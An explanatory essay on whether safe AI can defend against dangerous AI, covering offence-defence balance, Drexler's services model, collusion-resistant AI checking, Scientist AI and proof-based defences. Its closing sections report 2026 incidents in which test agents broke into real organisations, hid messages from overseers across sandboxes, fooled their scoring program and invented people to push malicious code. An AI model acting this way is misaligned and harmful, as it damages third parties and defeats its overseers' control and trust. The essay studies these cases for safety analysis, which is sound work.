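# Using safe AI to defend against dangerous AI, and the cost of ruling it out

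## What does it mean to defend against dangerous AI with safe AI?

Defensive AI is any AI system that people use to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm done by other AI systems or by people using them. A filter that catches machine-written scam emails counts, and so would a far more capable program that hunts for a hostile AI on a country's networks. Interest in the idea comes from a disagreement over dangerous AI, meaning AI that could cause a catastrophe. Some people think nobody should build the most advanced systems. Others answer that somebody will build dangerous ones regardless, and that a world without advanced AI would then have weaker tools to defend itself. Both sides sometimes leave unclear which danger they mean and what would make an AI safe, though their arguments depend heavily on both.

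### Two sources of danger

An AI system can do catastrophic harm because people misuse it or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped produce, discusses the two separately, under the headings of malicious use and malfunctions.

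Computer crime is the clearest example of misuse. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Developers can use such a tool to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to find flaws to exploit. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

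A recent example of misalignment occurred in July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, about the case. He replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained them. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to break into another company, and an agent that carries out its task by means its makers would have forbidden is misaligned in the sense used here. One common cause of misalignment is goal misspecification, in which developers write down an objective that only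 roughly matches what they want.

The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The Hugging Face attack did not go that far. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

Which AI systems can help with defense depends on where the danger comes from. A defender facing a human criminal can use the same model the criminal uses and has no particular reason to distrust it. But if the danger is a misaligned model, a second model that the same company trained in the same way may have the same fault.

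### What "safe" can mean

Narrow AI is a system built for, or confined to, a bounded set of tasks, and much hangs on that "or".

A program built only to sort malicious software from harmless files is safe mainly because it can do nothing else, such as form a plan of its own. But people may still be able to misuse a narrow tool, and for some tools that is the whole problem. Models that predict the structure of proteins, for example, can help people find medicines or toxins. It is also debatable whether all such models are narrow. Bengio and colleagues class the broader ones as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to so many tasks.

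A general model confined to one task is different because it could do much more. Its operators hold it to that task by limiting the tools, data and network connections it can reach. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that helps security researchers look for unknown software flaws, is roughly this kind of system. It reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. A system like this is only as safe as its confinement, and LeCun's complaint was about leaky sandboxes.

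Another kind of defender is a general agent that people believe shares our aims. Its operators trust it to choose its own means, and perhaps to chase an attacker faster than any person could follow. The weak point is the belief that it shares our aims. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test poorer evidence than it used to be.

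The dispute changes with the sense chosen. Someone who wants to forbid advanced AI probably has no objection to the malware sorter, and the sorter's good record does nothing to show that anyone should trust an autonomous agent with a power grid. Equally, an argument that nobody can verify an agent's aims leaves the confined model standing. (Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many task-focused services, none of which needs to be an agent with lasting goals, is an attempt to get the benefits without extending that trust.)

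### Kinds of defence

Defences also differ in when they act. Prevention denies an attacker the means to attack. Hardening strengthens a system or a society against attack in advance. Detection finds an attack that has begun, and response limits and repairs the damage. Most of these examples come from Bengio and colleagues, who use slightly different categories: resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to a shock.

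| Kind of defence | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | An AI company cuts off a user who tries to get attack code from its model | A DNA supplier screens its orders for dangerous genetic sequences |
| Detection | Software flags unusual activity on a network | A monitoring network picks up a pathogen early in an outbreak |
| Hardening | Developers find and patch a flaw before anyone exploits it | Governments stockpile vaccines and protective gear |
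| Response | Operators isolate infected machines and rebuild them from offline backups | Health workers trace contacts and quarantine them |

Several of these measures, such as quarantine and offline backups, need no AI. AI might let defenders work faster and on a larger scale, for example by watching all the traffic on a network, rewriting large amounts of old and fragile code, or shortening the search for a drug. How much it would help is mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harm from AI, and they drew their examples from threats that did not involve AI.

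### Who has the advantage

Whether a defence is worth having depends partly on how much an attacker must spend to beat it. The offence-defence balance compares that amount with what the defender must spend to stop the attack. In an example that *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) takes from the earlier military literature, a state must spend $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, so the balance is 3:1.

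They then make this more general. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect. Choose some level of success, S*. Their measure is

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger R means an easier attack. In the example, R is one third. If a new AI tool let the attacker do the same damage for $500,000, R would rise to 2.

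R depends on D because the ratio can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is worth very little because the enemy can go round it, and a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. Their simple model of undiscovered software flaws is similar. Extra spending on both sides at first favours the attacker, who gets better at finding flaws, and later favours the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to fix. The model doesn't show which of these stages real software is in.

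Other writers measure the balance by the damage done or by the difficulty of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sensibly suggests setting this disagreement aside and asking how AI will shift the balance, since we would like defenders to be further ahead whichever side leads now.

That is hard to predict, because most of the abilities in question are dual use: they help both attackers and defenders, though not necessarily equally. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that attack is often easier, since exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Having a better model also does not guarantee a successful defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may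 not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general policy for such cases, which he called differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and very difficult to make any ban watertight. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* finds an early example of the idea in the school of Mo Zi in ancient China, whose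 members spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack in order to make aggressive war impractical.

Dual use makes the policy awkward to apply. Bostrom regarded a development that advances attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it and so widen their lead over potential enemies. He counted that as an advantage, an exception that matters a great deal for AI.

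### What to do about it

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, argues in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that attackers usually have the advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders must find them all, and a patch can take months to reach every user. A virus copies itself, but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. An AI far smarter than humans might also invent weapons that nobody can foresee or prepare for. The group thinks digital signatures might give defenders an advantage against faked media, but for the other threats it concludes "let's not build this technology in the first place".

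The point about patches seems strong, but the point about the single flaw is weaker than it looks. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, a defender who searches hard enough leaves few flaws for attackers to find. A larger problem is that the conclusion holds only if nearly everyone abstains, and any proposal for a ban would have to secure that. If one capable government or company carries on, an advantage for attackers is a reason to want defences sooner.

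A second view is that people should build advanced AI slowly and give it to defenders first. Bostrom's paper takes a similar position on nanotechnology, where he wanted defences "deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". For AI, that would mean withholding a strong new model from the public while the people who maintain software, hospitals and power grids use it to find weaknesses in those systems. Bengio and colleagues mention one version, in which governments encourage AI companies to offer early and discounted access for such work. Bostrom did not argue for building AI slowly, however. He listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, arguing that its dangers will have to be faced eventually and that it could help with other dangers.

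Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave one reason for caution about releasing models at a US Senate hearing in 2023. A company that runs a model on its own machines can monitor its use and withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and Amodei said of such a model, "It's entirely out of your hands". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) also includes his later statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The trouble with giving defenders access first is that someone has to decide who they are, and their head start has to last long enough for them to use it.

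LeCun, by contrast, wants to spread AI widely so that everyone can defend themselves. He made this argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the parameters of its most powerful language models. He said society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad people never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He applied this to misaligned systems as well as to misuse. Whether AIs behaved badly by design or by accident, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies do. He also has a political reason, calling the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

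Some of his evidence is now dated. He told TIME that, according to a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, AI systems at the time gave no real help with biological weapons, though he granted that future systems were "a different story". In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices such help.

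TIME's interviewer raised a better objection, that police and armies work because they hold a monopoly on force, which open models would take away. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons. This does not really answer the objection, since equal access to guns is not how the police keep order. The argument that bad actors will trail behind also has a gap. If everyone can download a model on the same day, bad actors can trail only in skill, money, computing power or numbers. That might be enough in software, where even PauseAI thinks that by far most people are on the side of defence, but it is less reassuring where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

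LeCun's position had not softened by October 2026, when he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He blamed the Hugging Face attack on bad oversight and badly built sandboxes. This implies that the remedy is better containment, which is much more modest than using a smarter AI to stop a dangerous one. People on every side of the argument could accept it.

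## Why might rejecting all advanced AI leave us less safe?

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made the fullest early case for using advanced AI to defend against dangerous AI. It responded to a scenario that many people worried about AI then expected, in which one AI agent learns to improve itself, becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and takes control before anyone can stop it. Bostrom had analyzed this danger at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

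He accepted that such an agent would be dangerous. But he argued in section 32 of his report that the people facing it could already have used another kind of superintelligent AI to prepare.

### Services before agents

The argument depends heavily on the order of events. An AI service, in Drexler's sense, does a task that somebody has asked for. His standard example is a translation program, which would do better if it knew more history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any person knows, but would still use all that knowledge to translate. He uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean a collection of systems that can together do any task people want, including developing new services.

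He thinks such services can come before superintelligent agents because AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. If AI can gradually take over human work in general, it can take over these jobs too, and each improvement then speeds up the next. Progress could become extremely fast without any single system rewriting itself. Anyone with tools good enough to build a superintelligent agent could more easily use them to build superintelligent services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents are "not central, they are products".

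Drexler writes that broad services "will (or readily could)" come first. The qualification matters because if services merely could come first, somebody has to choose to build them first, and somebody else may choose otherwise. Drexler thought the incentive to build risky self-improving agents was "remarkably small", because services would deliver everything useful that an agent could.

That seems too optimistic. Someone who wants more money may well prefer an agent that earns it unsupervised to a set of services that keeps asking for instructions. Drexler mentions money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem. He also expected the wish to realise an old dream to eventually lead people to build general agents "unless actively prevented". He never assumed that dangerous agents would stay unbuilt, so his scheme needs defences.

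### Preparing before there is an opponent

The next step is to apply the services to security. Drexler relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a very intelligent machine need not have kind goals, but it also implies that great intelligence can serve a narrow, mundane goal, such as checking a design for weaknesses.

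Countries already have police, intelligence services, arms control and defensive weapons, but much of what they use for defence can also be used to attack. Deterrence works by threatening to strike back, and one country's preparations frighten its neighbours into making their own. Drexler hoped that superintelligent services could design "impartial, genuinely defensive" protection that avoids this arms race, but he doesn't describe such a system in any detail.

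The defenders' great advantage would be time, because no superintelligent agent could interfere with their preparations until one existed. A civilisation with superintelligent services could also devote enormous resources to the work, and Drexler suggests that these might be "literally astronomical". He expects civilisations to want this protection for the same reason Bostrom expected agents to seek resources and security, which is that they help with nearly any other goal. Defenders could therefore start with as large a lead as they liked in planning, intelligence gathering and equipment.

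Drexler's distinction in section 31 between "superpowers" and "supercapabilities" matters here. Bostrom listed six superpowers that a superintelligent agent might have: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. By his definition, an agent has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are merely enormous by present standards. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, but whether it also brings superpowers depends on what abilities everyone else has.

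Suppose, for example, that a program could find in an hour every software flaw that today's security researchers would find in ten years. Loose on today's internet, it might well have the hacking superpower. But if the owners of every important network had spent years running an equally good program and repairing the flaws it found, the same program would find very few, even though it was just as capable.

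The distinction is right, and people who argue from "much smarter than us" to "able to defeat us" often skip it. But it does not show that no monopoly will arise, as Drexler acknowledges. Automated AI research might open a large gap between the leader and the next competitor, which could give the leader a decisive advantage. In section 34 he adds that fast progress with proprietary tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one place. For instance, a government might secretly develop better computer hardware and run services that no other country could run even with stolen software, which would make everyone else's preparations much less effective.

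### The four measures

Drexler next lists what a prepared world would do, beginning with design contests in which AI systems on a "red team" invent attacks and others on a "blue team" invent ways to block them. He wants the simulations to give attackers better kinds of weapons, perhaps including some that may turn out to be impossible, but to give defenders far more of everything. The aim is to learn how large an advantage defenders need to win by an ample margin. To be thorough, the contests would have to cover designs for nearly every technology that anyone could ever build, and it's hard to see how the organisers would know when they had done so.

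The winning defences would then go into service early, with more equipment and computing power than they seem to need. Drexler presents this as a strong form of Bostrom's differential technological development.

His remaining two measures would run continuously. One is surveillance of physical capabilities, in which defenders would gather enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what each potentially untrustworthy actor could physically do. They would need to know roughly how many robots, laboratories and weapons a hostile AI could command, but not what it wanted, which may be impossible to find out. The limit should not be too cautious, because defenders who assume that everyone has a hidden arsenal will have to treat everyone as an enemy.

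Physical security means having enough resources on hand to block a threat before it grows. Crude security might require harsh interventions or strict limits on what people may own. Drexler presumes that better-designed security would allow milder measures.

This approach is attractive because it does not depend on making the dangerous agent share our aims. Drexler says his scheme does not assume that problem has been solved. It does require that people can trust the defensive services, and whether a system confined to its tasks will stay confined is a separate, difficult question.

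The scheme has other gaps. Section 32 concerns agents that try to dominate the world "by physical means", but Bostrom's list also included hacking and manipulation. Drexler's response to hacking points to seL4, an operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its security, and he calls such guarantees "unhackable". That word is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down, and most of the world's software has no proof at all. Drexler offers much less on manipulation. He writes elsewhere in the report that systems which please the people they harm raise "potentially intractable questions".

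Speed is another worry. If services propose and people decide, an agent that does both itself may act first. Drexler replies that people can approve a strategy in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan and revise, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike. He thinks that with superintelligent advice, events would rarely be both completely unforeseen and too fast for human choice. This is a decent reply for attacks that resemble something from the design contests, but it is less reassuring about attacks nobody imagined.

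The largest gap in Drexler's argument is political. He calls the preparation "unopposed", and perhaps no AI would oppose it, but people would. Surveillance that covers every potentially untrustworthy actor has to cover governments and their armies, which have never welcomed inspection. A government might also learn from its own services that whoever strikes first is certain to win, which would make the preparation period the most dangerous of all. Drexler sets these problems aside as "thorny, path-dependent questions" before describing his stable world.

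### What would be lost

In section 32, Drexler compares the AI services he proposes with a single AI agent that has good values, takes control of the world and runs it for everyone's benefit. He thinks that nobody could define human values in a way most people would accept, that nobody could build a system people would trust with the job, and that powerful states would try to stop it. These are good reasons to prefer the services to such an agent, but they don't establish whether the services are better than having no advanced AI, and the section doesn't add up what we would lose by going without it.

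In section 20, Drexler responds to an argument for ruling out asking superintelligent question-answering systems for help with AI safety. Critics say that nobody could trust any one of these systems, and that if people used some of them to check the others, the systems would collude. Drexler thinks people could prevent collusion by giving the systems different training, information and roles. If so, he writes, the prospects for solving AI safety problems "would be greatly improved".

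In section 26 he makes the stronger claim that such systems could solve more problems of AI control than they create. In section 14 he suggests that services could, for example, predict which actions people would disapprove of and help to design, analyse, monitor and upgrade AI systems, including the agents that people are worried about. In his overview he adds that a well-prepared world, with extensive superintelligent security resources, "need not be vulnerable" to a later takeover by superintelligent agents.

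The natural inference is that people who refuse all such systems lose both help in working out how to control AI and the defences that might protect them if control fails. Drexler doesn't quite draw this conclusion, and it needs premises that he did not defend together.

### The cost argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument that rejecting all advanced AI has a cost in safety goes like this:

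1. Dangerous AI will probably arise even if many people refuse to build it.
2. People can use some advanced AI systems safely.
3. Those systems would substantially reduce the harm that dangerous AI does.
4. Nothing else would reduce it as well.

Therefore, rejecting every advanced AI system would leave people more exposed to dangerous AI than they need to be.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If a ban stopped everyone from building dangerous AI, there would be no dangerous AI to defend against. Giving up the defences would then not make us less safe from AI, though we might still lose other benefits, such as medicines. The word "many" in the premise is therefore important, and much of the dispute over bans is about whether a ban could get everyone to abstain.

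Suppose instead that dangerous AI is coming but that nobody can use any advanced system safely. Defenders who built one would then add to the danger. Safe use has to include the wider effects of developing a system, because a program may do its defensive job perfectly while the methods behind it help a criminal group to build a weapon. If we counted that as safe use, we could say that advanced AI can be used safely, but only by ignoring the damage.

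The safe systems also have to be useful. The malware sorter is about as safe as AI gets, but it would do nothing against an engineered virus. Citing the sorter to show that AI can be safe and a superintelligent strategist to show that it can be useful doesn't show that any one system can be both. Drexler's services are meant to be both, but their success depends on whether a system can have superintelligent ability at its task and no dangerous ambitions outside it.

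The last premise gets the least attention, and section 32 does not compare AI defences with any others. If measures that need no AI, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, would stop as many attacks as AI would, then rejecting AI would lose us money and convenience but would not make us less safe. A defender of the argument will probably say that ordinary measures are too slow against an attacker who uses AI. That is plausible in software, where an attack can spread within hours, but less obviously true of a sealed building or a stock of masks.

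Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about 41%. That might still justify keeping some systems, since the harm in question is catastrophic, but it is a long way from the confidence with which people often make the argument. (The premises aren't really independent. If dangerous AI turns out to be easy to build, it may also be harder to stop.)

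Even if every premise is true, the argument counts only against rejecting all advanced AI. Someone can accept it and still want to ban autonomous agents or keep the strongest models off the open internet. Drexler held roughly this view. He argued that general agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services provide, and that it would be wise to avoid tasks that require a machine to understand human welfare as a whole until someone has solved that problem. His report therefore gives little support to a company that cites the need for defence as a reason to build the most capable agent it can. The company would have to show that its agent is safe, that it would help, and that something less dangerous would not be enough.

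### Drexler's own reservations

Drexler discusses the risks of his own proposal in section 14 of his report. Services that can develop any kind of AI can also develop the self-improving agents he wants to guard against, which he grants could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. He admits that such services would make these agents easier to build. The services could also empower "bad actors" in ways nobody has yet imagined, although they might help defenders detect such people. He also worries that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, since there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems.

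These concessions are central to the argument that rejecting advanced AI would leave us less safe. The same technology would supply the defences and make the danger more likely, so we can't treat the danger as fixed when we estimate how much of it the defences would remove. Drexler's answer is that responsible people must have the services first, for long enough to find the weaknesses and put the defences in place. He doesn't estimate in section 32 how long that would take.

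He also doesn't claim to have shown how to get there. He calls the four measures an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination", and says that his analysis "raises more questions than it can explore". The open questions include who would write the security policies, what kind of constitution could keep them in place, and how powerful governments might come to see the arrangement as in their interest. It is fair to read section 32 as an argument that a safe world containing hostile superintelligent agents is possible, which was worth arguing because many people had assumed it wasn't. The section gives little idea of how likely such a world is.

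In 2023, after the arrival of large language models such as GPT-4, he went back over most of the report. He thought his general picture had held up well, though the technology was nothing like what he had expected. He had imagined many specialised systems. Instead, one general model could provide many different services, and its generality made it easier to specialise. But language models had also weakened his case that general agents would be complicated to build. They could readily play the part of a dangerous agent if prompted, and he now thought general agents were likely to be developed despite their reduced value. The risks in section 14 had become more concrete and more urgent. He skipped sections 26 to 37, including all of section 32, as outside his focus or too broad to summarise.

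Section 32 relies on defences being built before the agents they protect against. By 2026, companies were running general agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had built anything close to the security services that section 32 describes. This does not refute the section, which is about superintelligent agents, but it does suggest that companies will not wait for the defences before they build the agents.

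His review also ended with a different emphasis. He expected the main threat to come from misaligned humans, meaning people who do harm with AI through irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power. If he is right, dangerous AI is harder to avoid, because a single reckless group with a capable model is enough. Defence is also harder, because human opponents already exist, whereas under Section 32 defenders would have a long time to prepare before their opponent exists. Human opponents can buy or steal many of the same services as the defenders, and the surveillance intended for machines would have to cover them.

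## Can an AI be capable enough to defend and still be safe to use?

The case for keeping some advanced AI depends on building systems that are strong enough to stop an attack and safe enough to run. People have proposed several ways to do this, each meant to keep the system's skill while removing something that would make that skill dangerous, such as unlimited time or the ability to act. A sceptic can reply that the skill itself is dangerous, because any system that can stop an attack could also carry one out.

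### Limits on the task

The usual worry about a very capable agent is that almost any lasting goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. Drexler replies in section 19 of his report that practical tasks come to an end. Customers want a job done by a certain date and at a certain price. Suppose a company has a system look for flaws in one program for eight hours on ten machines, then shuts it down. Seizing a data centre would be a poor way to do the job, since it would probably take longer than the job itself. Developers can also limit what a system may act on and which side effects they will accept, just as the software in a self-driving car drives only particular cars, usually on particular streets.

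Drexler thinks even a very broad service breaks down into tasks of this kind, each with a budget and an endpoint. One system asks users what they want, another picks the tools, and others supply resources or check the result's quality.

Some defensive tasks are like translation in Drexler's example, where the system takes in text and returns text. A program that repairs old code needs no network connection, and people can test the repaired code before they use it. But a system that chases an intruder through a live network has to act on that network, often before anyone can review what it proposes. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation.

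A deadline limits how long a system works, but not how it tries to succeed in that time. If cheating is the quickest way to finish, a tight deadline may encourage it. The most important limits are then those outside the system, such as having no network connection, and people have to set those up correctly.

### Several systems that check one another

Suppose a government wants to check a piece of software for a back door, but nobody trusts the only AI systems able to find one. Drexler would ask several of them, have others criticise the answers, and rely on differences between the systems to prevent collusion.

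Drexler argues that collusion is easier when the actors are few and alike, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if only some of them take part. It also helps if they all know that these conditions hold. Designers should therefore use many different systems, some with opposing objectives, and have each make a single decision that the others mostly can't see. Each system would run as a fixed copy that carries no memory from one problem to the next and receives only the information its problem requires. Any one critic could then expose a misleading answer.

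Most of the benefit comes from the systems being different. If ten critics each have a 50% chance of reporting a bad answer and their failures are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they are ten copies of one model and miss the same bad answers, the chance could be as high as 50%, the same as with a single critic.

The hardest case is a group of superintelligent systems that work out that the others exist and collude without communicating. Drexler answers that such systems would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching them, which would make collusion risky. This is reasonable if the others really are unlike them. He also assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system, which proved to be a strong assumption in 2026.

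### Prediction without action

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to do without goals altogether. He and another group of co-authors set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would estimate probabilities and take no actions. One part of it would produce theories that might explain the available data, and give each theory a probability. Another part would use those theories to answer questions. To estimate whether an action would cause harm, it would average over them:

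P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

For example, a hospital's security agent proposes to disconnect a server. The most likely theory, at 90%, is that the server is idle, in which case the chance of harm is 1%. But there is a 10% chance that it carries alarms from the wards, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. Averaged over both theories, the chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%. Operators who accept at most a 1% risk would block the action, but would have allowed it if they had considered only the most likely theory. Bengio and his co-authors want to use the system for scientific research and to check other people's agents in this way.

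If training really produces a system with no preference about how the world turns out, that system has nothing to gain by lying. Misuse is a bigger problem. A criminal can ask a predictor which attack is most likely to work and then carry it out himself. Someone can also turn the predictor into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then performs that action. The design therefore protects much more against misaligned AI than against misuse. It was also still a research plan when it was published, with no track record to judge.

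### Answers that come with a proof

An AI can also supply evidence that people can check without trusting the AI. It can write a program along with a proof that the program has some property, for instance that no input can make the program write outside its own memory. A small separate program then checks every step of the proof, and would reject a false proof from a hostile AI. Users need to trust only the checker and their own statement of the property.

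As with the seL4 operating-system core, the proof covers only what the statement includes. A program could satisfy the memory property and still send everyone's passwords to a stranger. A hostile AI could look for a program that meets the stated requirement but does harm in a way the requirement doesn't cover.

Proofs also work better for some designs than others. Engineers can specify exactly what an arithmetic circuit should compute and check a design against that specification. An AI-designed medicine would still need laboratory work and trials, because nobody can describe as precisely how a human body will respond to a drug.

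### Must a defender be able to attack?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short online post, makes the sceptic's case that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against. Given the same resources, the defender must be able to do all the damage the attacker could. It may be better or worse than the attacker at a given skill, and may need extra skills, such as tracking suspects. The claim covers only defences that last indefinitely and do not themselves ruin humanity's prospects. The post says that it does not argue for the thesis well and that the thesis may be too strong.

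The reasons it offers are still good. Attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. People who protect a network have to understand operating systems and how they fail, which is why a reformed hacker can be useful to a security team. Both sides also search for weaknesses. And a conflict that is lopsided overall can include evenly matched fights, which is why an occupying army and a guerrilla force both need soldiers who can shoot.

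The thesis holds well for existing software with unknown flaws in it. A system that finds a flaw before the attackers do has already done much of the attackers' work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published a test on a simulated company network that it had hardened, with no route in planted for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two OpenAI models, took control of the target systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A defender who wanted to find the same weaknesses first would have needed something with much the same abilities. (The network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off one important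 Windows protection, so the result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-run company.)

The thesis fails for a program with a proof of correctness. If the proof rules out every input that could make the program write outside its memory, no attacker who relies on such an input can succeed, however capable. The program itself can't attack anyone, because it only does a fixed job, such as opening image files. The post concedes that a defender can sometimes exclude a whole category of flaws like this without studying each one.

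The AI that wrote the proof is a harder case, because an AI that is good at proofs is probably also good at finding flaws. When an attempt to prove a program safe fails, the point of failure is often where the flaw is. But the AI can work on a computer with no outside connection, and only the finished program has to be exposed to attackers.

The thesis seems roughly right about the abilities defenders need at some stage, but wrong about what they have to deploy. Its conclusion that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI" doesn't follow if a strong system can help build a simple, lasting defence beforehand. Where no such defence exists, as with fragile old software or an attack already under way, defenders probably need an agent with dangerous skills, and its safety then depends on its aims or its confinement.

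### Test agents that reached real systems

The easiest kind of defender to build today is a general model confined to a task, and the security tests of 2026 showed unusually clearly how that confinement can fail. The largest case is the July attack on Hugging Face. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

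OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. The instructions ruled out other methods, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another.

Some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, found an unintended way to leave messages for other agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They spent most of their effort on fooling the program that scored their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They were trying to get round a check on their methods that OpenAI had never put in place.

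The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this one. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the group useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

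All of these agents had a bounded task and a limited budget, roughly as Drexler recommended. These limits did not keep them within bounds, and the limited budget may even have made things worse. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them into the risky experiments, since those agents had the least to lose. Drexler could fairly reply that he meant systems developed for a bounded task, and that OpenAI had given a bounded task to a general agent, but companies now have general agents.

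Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also got into the systems of three organisations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that case and reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two outside testers had found further attempts to break into real systems, some successful.

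AISI, one of those testers, had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

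No agent escaped its sandbox in that test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but included no rules for using the open internet. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, which gave agents reason to think no permitted solution existed. These setup errors can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

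### How often agents leave their task

AISI's researchers then looked for a safe way to measure the behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used other AI models to simulate the outside world, so no agent could reach a real system. The team had a model write 100 scenarios in which several attempts at a hard security challenge had already failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, again without the developer's filters.

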